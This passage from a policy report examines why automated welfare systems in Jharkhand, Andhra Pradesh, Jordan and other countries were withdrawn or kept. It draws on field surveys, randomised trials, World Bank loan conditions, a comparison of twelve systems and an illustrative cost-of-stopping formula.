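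The price was meant to deter theft. A dealer who gets rice almost free can profit by selling it on the open market, but has little to gain if the shop price is close to the market price. MicroSave Consulting's *Experimenting with cash transfers in food subsidies* (2019), an evaluation supported by the central food ministry, found that the state had not prepared the banks or the records for the cash transfers. When Airtel Payments Bank automatically opened Aadhaar-linked accounts for people, their subsidy moved to these newer accounts without their knowledge. Other payments went to dead relatives' accounts. Some banks refused to pay out less than Rs 2,000, and banks often took overdue loan instalments from the subsidy.

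The state also stopped the subsidy for anyone who bought no rice for two months in a row. Many people thought they would lose the ration card itself, so they bought rice even when the subsidy had not arrived. A family of five then paid Rs 815 for a month's ration that used to cost Rs 25.

### Three surveys with the same answer

Student volunteers coordinated by the economist Jean Drèze and the researcher Nazar Khalid surveyed 13 randomly chosen villages at the end of January 2018. South Asia Citizens Wire published their findings in *India* (2018), and Scroll.in's *Food or cash?* gives the sample as 244 families. MicroSave Consulting did its survey in March, and in April the state carried out a social audit, a public review that includes village meetings.

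| | Volunteers, January | MicroSave Consulting, March | State audit, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in Nagri | 244 | 423 | 8,370 |
| Subsidy payments received | 2.1 of 4 on average | 38% received all 5 | 17% received all 6 |
| Households never paid | Not reported | 13% | 13% |
| Time spent | 12 hours for the latest ration | 6 hours a month on bank visits | About 13 hours to withdraw the latest payment |
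| Preferred the old system | 97% | 96% | 96.9% |

The volunteers found that families had collected only 2.5 of the four rations due to them. There is no comparable figure from before the pilot, when some families may also have missed rations. According to MicroSave Consulting's data, the average shop sold about 8.1 tonnes of rice a month just before the pilot and about 6.3 tonnes during it, a fall of 23 percent. Some of the difference may be rice that dealers used to record as sold and keep for themselves, but there is little doubt from the surveys that families also lost food.

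MicroSave Consulting estimated that collecting the subsidy cost recipients Rs 371 a month, nearly half of what a family of five received. Most of that was a day's lost wages, so the cost was lower for people who had no work to miss.

### Ten months to a decision, one day to carry it out

Protests began almost as soon as the pilot started. On 26 February 2018, people from Nagri marched to Ranchi with the support of several opposition parties. The Wire reported more than a thousand marchers, while Drèze, quoted in Counterview's *As 96.9% Jharkhand's Nagri residents oppose Direct Bank Transfer* (2018), wrote that there were thousands. The government did not accept the volunteers' results and promised its own audit.

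The audit confirmed them. Of the 38 village assemblies that discussed the pilot, 36 rejected it outright and two would accept it only after a complete overhaul. On 28 May the state asked the central government for permission to stop, arguing that the pilot violated the national food security law. It did not explain why it had started the pilot. "Policies cannot be cancelled just like that," an official told The Wire while the state waited for a reply.

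The central government agreed on 6 August, 70 days after the request, and the next day the state ordered shops to sell rice at Rs 1 a kilo again (The Wire, 2018). MicroSave Consulting says the ministry ended the pilot because of its evaluation, while press reports stress the protests and the state's request. Both probably mattered, because the protests led to the audit, and the ministry that supported the evaluation had to approve the withdrawal.

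The state could act quickly because the ration shops had never closed. The same 56 dealers were still selling the same rice, and 94 percent of the customers surveyed still identified themselves to them by fingerprint. Jharkhand had also kept supplying cheap rice everywhere outside Nagri, so its warehouses and delivery routes were in use. Officials could restore the old system by changing the price and stopping the bank transfers, without re-registering anyone or finding a new supplier.

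Dealers had good reason to cooperate. The pilot had lengthened their hours and made them handle large sums of cash, and two-thirds said their profits had fallen. All 30 dealers MicroSave Consulting interviewed wanted the old system back.

Three other Indian territories, Chandigarh, Puducherry, and Dadra and Nagar Haveli, had tried a different kind of cash transfer. They stopped supplying the ration shops and let people buy food on the open market. By 2018 cash had become settled policy there, according to Firstpost's *Withdrawal of cash pilot scheme in Jharkhand*. Bringing back rations would first have required rebuilding the supply. The territories may also have kept the cash because it worked better in towns with more banks, so the comparison does not prove that closing the shops made the policy permanent.

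Nagri had only about 0.2 percent of Jharkhand's 5.7 million ration cards. No one reported that its families received any redress. The Right to Food Campaign, an activist network, asked the state to compensate people who had lost rations, but officials would not tell The Wire what they planned to do for those people.

### Fingerprint checks at Jharkhand's ration shops

The system that Nagri's residents wanted back was itself automated. Jharkhand had recently introduced fingerprint machines in its ration shops, and *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured how the machines affected theft and people's rations.

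The state let researchers randomise the order in which 132 blocks, with about 15 million ration recipients, started the checks. Eighty-seven blocks started first and the other 45 later. The researchers measured leakage, the share of grain lost on the way, by surveying close to 4,000 households about what they had received and comparing the answers with the government's records of what it had sent.

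The checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before and spent slightly more time and money collecting it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the reform lost about 10 percent of the value of their benefits.

The machines had little effect on theft, partly because the state still sent each shop its full allocation, whatever the machine recorded. Another reason is that most of the theft came from dealers giving real customers less than they were owed, which a fingerprint check cannot stop.

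### Deducting grain that existed only on paper

In July 2017 the state introduced a rule called reconciliation. It used the sales records to work out how much grain each shop should have left and subtracted that amount from the next delivery.

A hypothetical shop receives 10 tonnes a month and records sales of 9 tonnes. The state assumes 1 tonne is left and sends 9. But if nobody has made this deduction for ten months, the recorded stock grows to 10 tonnes, and the state sends nothing. The dealer may have sold the missing grain illegally, or given it to customers whose fingerprints failed and not recorded the sales. In either case the shop is empty, and its customers lose their rations because of the dealer's misconduct or the machine's failure.

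The state sent out much less grain under the new rule, and leakage fell sharply. But roughly a fifth of the reduction came out of what households received in the blocks that had used the machines longest, and about a third in the other blocks. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the series of reforms. The evidence on reconciliation is weaker than that on the fingerprint checks because the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare periods before and after.

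Dealers protested that the state was charging them for grain they no longer had, and reports of people going without rations increased. The state suspended reconciliation after about four months. As in Nagri, the supply chain had kept running, so officials only had to send larger deliveries. The fingerprint checks stayed, so the state had paused one function rather than withdrawn the system.

The complaints covered both the income lost by dealers who had been stealing grain and the food lost by honest customers. Officials could have separated the two by writing off the old paper balances on the first day and deducting only new discrepancies. Dealers would then have had to account for grain from that day on, and shops would not have run out of grain because of past gaps. Customers of dealers who kept stealing would still have needed protection.

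Economists disagree about whether reconciliation worked. Both sides accept that the fingerprint checks alone brought "pain without gain". Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi argue that the brief period of reconciliation does not change this conclusion, while Muralidharan and his co-authors defend their finding that reconciliation reduced leakage. The fall in leakage was probably real, but part of it came from deducting balances that had built up over many months. A state can do that only once, so four months of data cannot show how much theft reconciliation would have prevented in the long run.

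### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier found much better results in Andhra Pradesh, where the state paid pensions and wages from the rural jobs programme through biometric smartcards. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes a trial in eight districts with a rural population of about 19 million. The banks first hired in those districts had made little progress by 2009, so the government started again with new ones.

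The researchers used a lottery to place 112 subdistricts in the first group and 45 in a comparison group. Another 139 formed a buffer, where enrolment could go ahead while the comparison group waited. The comparison areas therefore kept the old payment method for more than two years. In 2012 the researchers surveyed about 8,100 households.

Before the reform, workers collected their wages at post offices, which were often far away, and many left their papers with a local official who drew the money for them. Under the new system, a bank's contractor hired a local woman to hand out the cash in the village. Her machine compared the recipient's fingerprint with the copy stored on the recipient's card. People without cards could still collect money from her, and she recorded those payments by hand.

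After two years, only about half of payments in the first group went to people with cards. The researchers compared everyone in the two groups, with or without a card, so the results measure the effect of the decision to introduce smartcards, including the incomplete rollout.

| Outcome | Comparison areas | Change in smartcard areas |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
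| Delay between work and payment | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days less |
| Leakage in the jobs programme | 30.7% | 12.7 percentage points less |
| Households with work from the programme | 42% | 7.1 percentage points more |

Workers' reported earnings from the programme rose by 24 percent, while government spending on it did not change significantly. The leakage estimate is less precise than the others because the researchers had to correct for households with several job cards. Pension leakage, which was already low, fell by 2.8 percentage points.

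Fingerprints helped here because the theft was different: officials had been recording work in the names of real people who had neither worked nor been paid. Once such a person had a smartcard, an official could no longer collect the money without them. Leakage fell only among people with cards. Payments became faster for everyone in villages that had switched, with or without a card, so the improvement in speed probably came from the new paying agents, not the biometrics. This last comparison was not randomised.

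The researchers found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups lost out. Households at every point in the distribution did at least as well as households at the same point in the comparison areas. This does not rule out losses for particular households, because one can fall in the ranking while another takes its place. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw the manual payments as a loophole, but came to think they protected people whose cards or fingerprints failed. The payments probably also let some fictitious recipients stay on the rolls. In a later review of a decade of such reforms, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend that governments provide offline fallback options and put recipients' experience ahead of fiscal savings.

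### A popular scheme that officials nearly scrapped

Among people who had experience of the smartcards, 90 percent of workers and 93 percent of pensioners said they preferred them to the old system, and only 3 percent of each group disagreed. Still, 60 percent of the workers feared that the machine would fail when they came for their money. Some people who had received a card but never used it did not answer the question about preference. If all of them had preferred the old system, support for the smartcards would still have been 80 percent among workers and 90 percent among pensioners.

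The state government nevertheless came close to ending the scheme in 2013. Political leaders relied on local officials for news of the scheme, and these officials reported far more bad stories than good ones. Some of the officials had lost illicit income because of the smartcards. The recipients who gained were numerous and scattered, and had little reason to tell the government that their wages arrived ten days sooner. Muralidharan and colleagues say the government kept the scheme partly because of the survey and trial results. They are describing their own influence, but they worked closely with senior officials and were well placed to know.

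In Nagri, officials could have made the opposite error, because more than 90 percent of recipients and nearly all dealers did not know the telephone number for complaints. An official who judged the pilot by the number of calls would have thought it was going well. People protested by marching to the capital, which was possible partly because they lived close to it. Counterview's *97% don't want Direct Bank Transfer for food from ration shop* (2018) reported that the government planned to extend the pilot across the state if it succeeded. Families in a remote district would have found such a march much harder.

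Officials cannot correct for this by discounting complaints from people with a financial interest. That would have worked in Andhra Pradesh, but the dealers in Nagri had money at stake and were right about the harm. During reconciliation, dealers' complaints were partly self-serving and partly true.

A small random survey is a better guide. The volunteers found 97 percent opposition among 244 families. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The true margin was wider because they sampled whole villages, but opposition was so strong that this hardly matters. The state's audit was 34 times as large and produced the same result. Waiting for the audit, and then for permission, kept the pilot going for more than five months after the march.

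A survey of what most people prefer can miss losses among a minority. Under Jharkhand's fingerprint checks, the average household lost almost nothing, but households without a linked ID number lost a tenth of their benefits. Surveys also need to record whether people received their food or money, with separate results for those most likely to fail the check.

### What carries over to predictive systems

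The evidence on fallback channels applies to any system that controls access to money or food, including one that uses a formula. Nagri and reconciliation both show that a state with limited capacity can reverse course quickly if the old channel still works. But a working old channel also makes a good reform easier to abandon. In Andhra Pradesh, about half of payments in the smartcard areas still went to people without cards, so the state could have scrapped the scheme, though that would probably have been a mistake.

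The evidence on complaints also applies to predictive systems, but their errors are harder to survey. Families in Nagri knew when their money had not come. A Kenyan household can tell that its health insurance premium is too high to pay, but not whether the formula overestimated its income or the government set the rate too high for everyone. To count such errors, researchers need a separate measure of each household's income or consumption, like the survey data used in the Kenyan audit, and collecting it takes longer than asking people whether they got their rice.

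Reversal is also harder when the system determines who qualifies. Jharkhand's two reversals did not change the list of eligible households, so no family lost its entitlement when the old arrangements returned. A government that drops a poverty formula has to rank households another way, and some families who qualified under the formula may not qualify under the new method. The government could postpone these losses by keeping current recipients on the list, but people the formula had wrongly refused would still be without benefits.

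## Jordan's poverty-ranking algorithm and its World Bank funding

Jordan's main cash programme uses a formula to rank poor families and pays the poorest until all places are filled. The government launched the programme in May 2019 as Takaful and now calls it the Unified Cash Transfer programme. The World Bank has lent much of the money for its expansion, and released some of it only on the condition that Jordan revise the formula and apply it to more families. The government could therefore lose World Bank loans if it dropped the formula.

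### From application to cut-off

The National Aid Fund, the state agency that runs the programme, takes about 80 percent of the data on each applicant from a registry that connects 37 government bodies. Applicants supply the rest, including informal income, living expenses and their electricity and water meter numbers. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the fund then chooses families:

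1. It screens out households that fail basic conditions. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the head of the household cannot work for the state or the army, and the household must be below the official poverty line.
2. It ranks the remaining households with a formula that estimates their income and wealth from 57 weighted indicators. If a family has reported a higher income than the formula's estimate, the fund uses the reported figure.
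3. It enrols the poorest households first and works up the list until the places are full. It tells the others that they are "not among the poorest".

In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. At least 280,000 of them would have missed out even under a perfect ranking, though some would have failed the screening anyway. A family can also lose its place without becoming richer if poorer families apply.

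Families receive between 40 and 136 dinars a month (about $56 to $192). Until 2021, their ranking also determined the amount. The fund stopped this after people complained that it was arbitrary and confusing, and now pays according to family size and circumstances such as disability or old age. This partial rollback was probably easy because staff can work out the new amounts without the formula.

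The fund modelled the ranking on a proxy means test, the method also used to set Kenya's insurance premiums. In its vague technical description, the government mentions ten layers of households with 100 sub-layers each. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, could not tell from the description whether staff set the weights by hand or software learned them, so it is unclear whether the formula is AI in the narrow sense.

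### Cars, electricity and family size

A car less than five years old disqualifies a family, and an older one lowers its chances. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, people use old cars to fetch water. Mariam, a resident, blamed her family's car when they lost their payments in 2022, although they sometimes could not afford diesel for it. A local activist had six or seven other people's cars registered in his name so that their owners could apply. The fund says about a quarter of the families it pays own cars, so the car may not be why Mariam's family lost its payments.

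High electricity use also counts against a family. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 study in Amman in which almost three-quarters of low-to-middle-income households lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. A poor family in such a flat can therefore appear better off than it is, even though its higher bills leave it with less money. The indicator could still improve the ranking overall, because richer households may well use more power on average.

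The application form creates another error. The fund accepts living expenses only up to about 20 percent above income, a limit it introduced because many applicants had reported high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460. To enter his real expenses, he would have had to claim an income of about 383 dinars. That false figure could have kept him out of the program, because the fund ranks people by their reported income when that is higher than its estimate. He understated his expenses instead. Ten applicants said they had changed either their income or their expenses on the form.

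Family size matters too, but the fund counts only Jordanian members. Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children, so the formula treats most women with foreign husbands as living alone. Hiba, who has a Syrian husband and three children, received two emergency payments of 136 dinars during the pandemic but did not qualify for the later programmes. The citizenship rule excluded her, and the government could change it without changing the rest of the formula.

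### Seventy interviews and an unpublished formula

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 45 of them with people who had applied for Takaful or for aid they did not specify. It also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups about the programme. Neither the interviewees nor the Facebook users were a representative sample, and people who have lost their payments are more likely to look for help online. The investigation shows how the ranking can go wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how many poor families the ranking misses.

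Applicants mostly had to guess why the fund had rejected them. The fund would not release the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing". Even if they do change constantly, the fund could publish each version with a date.

The evidence on appeals is stronger because it comes from official figures. The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees working on Takaful, which is about 934 appeals per employee even if all of them handled appeals. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75 percent of applicants did not know they could complain about registration. The fund said it responded to 98 percent of grievances, but a response may not correct an error. One woman who appealed online received the same decision without an explanation.

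The fund replied that no single indicator excludes a family, except owning a newer car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. It also pointed to its 68 branches, 290 registration centres and mobile units for people who cannot apply online. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty. The Bank said it was helping the fund refine the formula and expected to disclose an evaluation in July 2023. It is unclear whether the Bank did so.

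### What the loans paid for

The World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project* (2022) gives the total as $1,014 million, of which $990 million was loans. The Bank tied about $708 million to conditions on the regular Takaful programme. It reimbursed the government once Jordan's Audit Bureau and other bodies had verified the results.

| What Jordan had to do | $ million |
|---|---|
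| Enrol and pay set numbers of eligible families | 397.0 |
| Revise the ranking method | 10.0 |
| Apply the revised method | 50.0 |
| Recheck families already in the programme | 39.3 |
| Move in families from an older aid programme who qualify under the formula | 75.0 |
| Stop new enrolment in the older programme and plan its closure | 35.2 |
| Pay people in the older programme digitally | 10.0 |
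| Extend the registry to other services and to climate shocks | 59.0 |
| Link families to employment support | 33.0 |

Part of the money depended on using the ranking. Three conditions, worth $135 million, required Jordan to revise the method, apply it, or use it to move families between programmes. Families whom the fund had chosen with the formula also counted towards the $397 million for enrolment. But the conditions did not prescribe indicators or weights, so Jordan could have removed the electricity indicator, for example, as part of a revision. The loans gave Jordan a financial incentive to repair the ranking rather than withdraw it permanently.

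They also rewarded Jordan for closing a possible fallback to new families. This was an older monthly programme that chose families by a different method, and the fund's board voted at the end of 2020 to stop enrolling new ones. The Bank favoured the change because its simulations showed that the Takaful formula was much better at identifying the poor. Petra, the state news agency, reported that the older programme still reached 50,044 families in December 2025. Jordan therefore still has another way to pay some people, but it may lack a good alternative method for choosing them.

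### If Jordan dropped the ranking

Dropping the ranking was riskiest in 2022. The Bank planned to cover the programme's whole estimated cost of $259 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and it had not yet released any of the $135 million tied directly to the formula. If Jordan had dropped the ranking then, it would have lost the $135 million and probably much of the enrolment money too, unless the Bank agreed to new terms.

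The loan terms could be changed. Ammon News reported that in June 2022 the government asked for changes to the latest $350 million loan, including the number of families and the amount each would receive. Dropping the formula would have been a harder request, because better targeting was one of the project's main aims.

The Bank expected Jordan to pay for the programme itself after 2023. It has since approved another $400 million for a wider set of reforms, and had disbursed $111 million of that money by January 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026). The remaining $289 million is about 80 percent of what Jordan budgeted for the fund's cash assistance in 2023, but the Bank will pay it out over several years.

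It is unclear how much of the remaining money depends on the formula. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment* (2025), a draft from before the loan's approval, lists nine proposed indicators that would trigger payments but gives no sums. Some concern targeting and a new social registry, and others early disaster warnings or the licensing of social workers, so Jordan would probably lose only part of the $289 million by dropping the ranking. It would also have less debt to repay, although replacing the money might mean borrowing on worse terms.

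### What has changed since 2023

The *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2026) from Jordan's Ministry of Planning and International Cooperation says the programme covers more than 190,000 families, up from 120,000 places in 2022, and reaches over 60 percent of the most vulnerable. The International Labour Organization had earlier found that Jordan's aid schemes together reached less than a third of people officially classed as poor. The two shares may be based on different definitions of poverty, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of the improvement. Petra's figure for the unified programme in December 2025 is only 19,887 families, but it may cover just part of the caseload.

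In May 2025 the government launched a strategy for the years to 2033 that still relies on a "national welfare formula" and the social registry. It is unclear which of the 57 indicators or their weights have changed. The World Bank warned in its draft assessment that benefits could be distributed unequally if Jordan did not refine the formula accurately and apply it openly. Yet the three actions it recommended were to appoint a specialist, run an information campaign and improve the complaints procedure, none of which would require Jordan to publish the formula or its error rates.

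The new complaints procedure was due in February 2026, and work on temporary arrangements had begun by January. It is unclear whether families now receive reasons they could challenge when they miss the cut-off.

The system is spreading to other benefits, which will make withdrawal harder. In 2024 the government approved a plan to use its existing registry for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). The World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program* (2025) aims to expand the social registry to 75 percent of the population and to provide health insurance to 150,000 people through an upgraded formula. If several services use one formula, a single mistake could deprive a family of both cash and health cover. The new registry's launch was delayed from the end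 of 2025 to June 2026, and it is unclear whether it has opened.

### A better formula or none?

The World Bank wants Jordan to improve the formula that ranks families by poverty, while Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking families and move to universal benefits. These would go to everyone in a category, such as children or people over a certain age, whatever their income.

Ranking is meant to concentrate a small budget on the people who need it most. The World Bank estimated that Takaful cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points, and that using the formula to reassign the older programme's places would cut it by another 0.4 points at no extra cost. These estimates probably overstate the system's benefits. The Bank compared who benefits using a survey from 2017–18, before Takaful existed, so it had to simulate which families would be admitted. Such a simulation can miss people who never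 apply, or whose car is still in the records after they have sold it.

Universal benefits avoid most of these errors because the state only has to check facts such as a child's age. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate by the consultancy Development Pathways that modest child, disability and old-age benefits would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, or less than 1 percent of GDP, rising to slightly more than 2 percent by 2035. The first-year cost is close to the 260 million dinars Jordan budgeted for the fund's cash assistance in 2023.

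Replacing Takaful with a scheme of similar total cost could still leave some families much worse off. The Bank's 2022 plan implied an average Takaful payment of about 93 dinars a month. If 280 million dinars a year went to a million people instead, each would get about 23 dinars a month. A family with four eligible children would receive about as much as before, but a poor working-age couple with no children or disability would get nothing. To protect all current recipients, Jordan would have to pay for both schemes, at least for a time.

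Human Rights Watch and the International Labour Organization argue that governments can find the money by raising revenue or moving it from elsewhere. Jordan, however, removed its bread subsidy in 2018 and has been replacing universal subsidies with targeted cash (Hickey and Steyn 2024, *Unified Cash Transfer Program*). The wider economic reforms of that period, including a higher sales tax, drew large protests, so further tax rises would be politically difficult.

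Human Rights Watch suggests phasing out the formula, starting with a benefit for children under a certain age and raising the age limit over time. In the meantime, it wants Jordan to publish the indicators and weights, and to make the foreign husbands and children of Jordanian women eligible. Frota, writing about such systems in general, would let predictions inform decisions about benefits but not determine them. In Jordan, this could mean that a caseworker visits families near the cut-off before the fund rejects them.

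Jordan has many more applicants than its 190,000 places. It could replace the formula with officials' judgment, a lottery or the older method, but none of these would obviously be fairer. Withdrawing the formula permanently makes sense only if there is enough money to pay everyone in the new categories. Until then, there is a stronger case for repairing the formula and publishing its errors.

The Bank could use its loans to support either course. It paid $11.3 million for the board's decision to stop enrolling families in the older programme, and could offer similar sums for an independent audit of the formula or the first stage of a child benefit. Its current programme already includes dedicated payments for 20,000 elderly and disabled people. If the fund makes these payments without ranking recipients by income, they could be a small test of the universal approach.

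## What separates the systems that were withdrawn from those that stayed

Jordan has used a formula to rank poor families since 2019, while Jharkhand ended its cash pilot after ten months. The table compares these two systems with ten others. Enrolment is the number enrolled at the time of the main ruling or decision, or the latest relevant count if there was no ruling or decision.

| System | Enrolled | Fallback channel | Technology | Paid for by | Legal ground | Outcome | Redress |
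|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, grant payments | About 15 million | None until 2018 | Contractor's | State | Flawed tender | Replaced, 2018 | Refund owed to SASSA, none to recipients |
| South Africa, relief grant checks | About 8 million | Applicants' own declarations | State's, with banks' data | State | Irrational checks | Running during appeal | None |
| Kenya, health premiums | None in July 2024, 18.7 million by early 2025 | Old fund, until late 2024 | State formula, consortium's platform | Members and hospitals | Poor consultation, premature launch | Running | None |
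| Kenya, Huduma Namba | Nearly 38 million | Old identity card | Unclear | State | Missing rules and assessment | Dropped, later replaced | No deletion ordered |
| Kenya, Maisha Namba | First users | None for new applicants | Unclear | State | Missing assessment | Paused twice, resumed | None |
| Jamaica, 2017 identity law | None | Passports, licences | Not yet chosen | State | Compulsion, excess data | Void | Not needed |
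| India, Aadhaar | About 1.1 billion | Other documents, at officials' discretion | State's, with licensed software | State | Privacy | Kept for welfare | None |
| Telangana, record matching | 1.9 million cards already cancelled | Home visits | Contractor's | State | No notice or hearing | Kept after recheck | Some cards approved |
| Jharkhand, cash for rice | 12,100 households | Ration shops | State's and banks' | State | No ruling | Withdrawn | None reported |
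| Jharkhand, grain deductions | 5.7 million cards | Full deliveries | State's | State | No ruling | Suspended | None reported |
| Andhra Pradesh, smartcards | Half of payments | Manual payment | Banks' contractors' | State | No ruling | Kept | Not applicable |
| Jordan, poverty ranking | 120,000 families in 2022 | Older programme, closed to new families | State's | State, with World Bank loans | No ruling | Running | None |

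Five of the twelve systems ended, if we count Jamaica's, whose law never came into force. Six stayed, and the twelfth, Maisha Namba, resumed after two pauses. Nobody has reported general compensation for the people wronged in any of these cases.

### Timing and fallback channels

Jamaica's law fits the idea that a system is easiest to stop early, but Kenya's health insurance does not, because appeal judges let it go ahead eleven days before its launch. Other systems were withdrawn late. Huduma Namba ended with nearly 38 million people in its database, and Cash Paymaster Services lost its contract after paying grants for about six years. The number of people enrolled seems to matter less than how many would lose money or a service on the day the system stopped.

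Fallback channels explain more of the table. All five systems that ended had a working alternative by then. Judges paused only one system that lacked a fallback for new applicants, Maisha Namba. They paused it twice and lifted both pauses within about two months. The causation could run the other way, because a government that wants to end a system has a reason to build an alternative. That may partly explain what happened in South Africa in 2018, but Jharkhand's alternative, its ration shops, was open before anyone thought of ending the pilot.

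But having a fallback was not enough to get a system withdrawn. Kenya still had its old insurance fund in September 2024. Andhra Pradesh could have gone back to paying everyone by hand, and Telangana could have visited families before cancelling their cards.

### Ownership and money

Ownership affects how long a handover takes once a government wants one. Private ownership slowed withdrawal in South Africa, where the contractor was the only organisation ready to pay the grants. But public ownership did not make withdrawal likely. Jordan runs its own formula, and SASSA is legally free to ignore a bank's answer, yet both governments have kept their systems.

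The effect on the budget is a good guide to whether a government wants to withdraw a system. Dropping the income checks on South Africa's relief grant might cost R20 billion a year, Kenya's formula brings in premiums, and Jordan received loans that rewarded the use of its ranking. By contrast, ending Huduma Namba or the cash pilot did not require the state to support many more people.

Jharkhand's grain deductions are the main exception, because the state gave up a large saving by withdrawing them. Everyone in the village could see the harm they did because the ration shops were empty, whereas a wrongly refused relief grant is visible mostly to the person refused.

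### Judges, protesters and ministers

Courts ruled against or restricted eight of the twelve systems, and three of those eight ended. Two of the four systems that no court ruled on also ended. These numbers are too small to compare as rates, but they show that a court ruling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to withdraw a system.

The timing of the courts' remedies explains much of the difference. The rulings on Jamaica's law and the Huduma cards took effect immediately, while stays, suspensions or appeals delayed those on the South African and Kenyan payment systems. In the South African grants case, the Constitutional Court used the extra 18 months to press the government to prepare.

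Organised opposition helped in Nagri, where people marched to the state capital. It has not yet changed the relief grant, although #PayTheGrants is well organised and won in the High Court. One difference is that the ration dealers, whom Jharkhand needed to distribute its grain, also objected to the pilot and the deductions. Opposition from the people who deliver a scheme is powerful whether or not it is right. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials nearly ended a scheme that about 90 percent of its users preferred.

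Political will is hard to test as an explanation because people usually infer it from whether a system was withdrawn. A change of government offers a fairer test, since it happens for reasons unrelated to the system. Kenya's new president dropped Huduma Namba after the 2022 election, but Telangana's new government kept the record-matching software it inherited in 2023. New leaders may find it easier to abandon a predecessor's project, but they also benefit from the money it saves.

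In ten of the twelve cases, a system was withdrawn if a fallback worked and withdrawal cost the government little, and stayed otherwise. The exceptions are the grain deductions, which ended even though they saved the government money, and the smartcards, which survived although manual payment still worked. This fit is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because it is easy to find a rule that fits most of twelve known outcomes.

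### Comparing the cost of continuing with the cost of stopping

A judge or minister deciding whether to stop a faulty benefit system can start with a simple comparison. The figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose N people are entitled to a monthly benefit b. The system wrongly refuses a share e of them and will keep doing so for T months if it stays on. If it stops now, a share d of the N people will go unpaid for D months.

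cost of continuing = e × b × N × T

cost of stopping = d × b × N × D

Take 10 million people, a benefit of $20, an error rate of 10 percent and a fault that would last 12 months:

| Choice | Calculation | Cost to eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for 12 months | 10% × $20 × 10 million × 12 | $240 million |
| Stop now without a fallback | 60% × $20 × 10 million × 3 | $360 million |
| Stop now with a fallback | 10% × $20 × 10 million × 3 | $60 million |
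| Build the fallback for 6 months, then stop | $120 million + $60 million | $180 million |

The benefit and the number of people appear on both sides, so they cancel. Stopping is cheaper whenever d × D is less than e × T. This is one reason large enrolment is a poor argument for keeping a system, unless it also makes the handover longer or less reliable.

South Africa's relief grant illustrates the comparison. On 25 November 2026, 22 months after the High Court ruling, Damons reported that the appeal judgment was still outstanding. Over those 22 months, an error rate of 35 percent would have cost eligible people an average of 7.7 months' benefit each. Stopping the checks would have done more harm only if it had left everyone unpaid for longer than that. The 35 percent is an old estimate, but even at 10 percent the break-even point would be 2.2 months without payments.

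The formula leaves out the cost of paying people who do not qualify, which was the Treasury's main concern about the relief grant. It counts late payments as lost, although a state can pay arrears after an interruption and rarely does so after a wrongful refusal. It also measures harm only in dollars, but three months without food money can permanently harm a family in a way that a small monthly loss would not. A court may also have to stop an unlawful system regardless of the formula's result.

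The most serious omission is governments' influence over T and D. If officials' failure to prepare would extend the interruption from three months to six, the cost of stopping without a fallback doubles to $720 million. A judge who accepts that figure will let the system run, so the government gains time by not preparing. After August 2017, SASSA missed four of its own deadlines for signing an agreement with the Post Office, according to the technology news site TechCentral, and then asked the Constitutional Court for another six months.

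Short extensions can also add up to a long delay. Each time South Africa's judges let the invalid grants contract continue, the extension could look cheaper than an immediate stop, but the contract ran for almost four and a half years after the 2014 order. A judge can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the fallback. In the example, spending nine months building a fallback before stopping the system costs $240 million, as much as leaving the fault in place for the full year.

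South Africa's eventual handover gives some idea of how far preparation can reduce disruption to recipients. According to GroundUp's *MPs relieved after SASSA briefing on social grant payments*, just over 700,000 of about 10.9 million recipients still collected cash at pay points in mid-August 2018. In October, the first month without the old contractor, officials delayed cash payments at pay points until the 8th to avoid congestion. If 700,000 people had waited a week, about 6 percent of recipients would have been paid a week late. In March 2017, nearly everyone had risked going unpaid for an unknown period.

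That estimate is a minimum because it leaves out other failures. TechCentral reported late payments to elderly, disabled and sick people earlier in the handover. The *5th Report to Minister of Social Development* (2018), by the committee overseeing the change, found that officials had again failed to tell recipients about a changed payment date. Recipients were furious because they had bills due before the 7th.

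The committee also reached some pay points and found nobody waiting. The old contractor had apparently paid people there on 3 and 4 October from EasyPay-branded mobile cash machines. Recipients told the committee that the fees were high but about the same as the fare to the nearest shop or bank. Even a prepared state can lose recipients to the supplier it has just replaced if its own service is slower.

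### Why richer states cancelled their systems

Doubts inside government were the most common reason for cancellation in the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues collected from richer countries. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mainly between February and September 2020. They coded the reasons for each cancellation, allowing more than one per case, and studied 12 cases in more depth, with 23 interviews.

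| Reason | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

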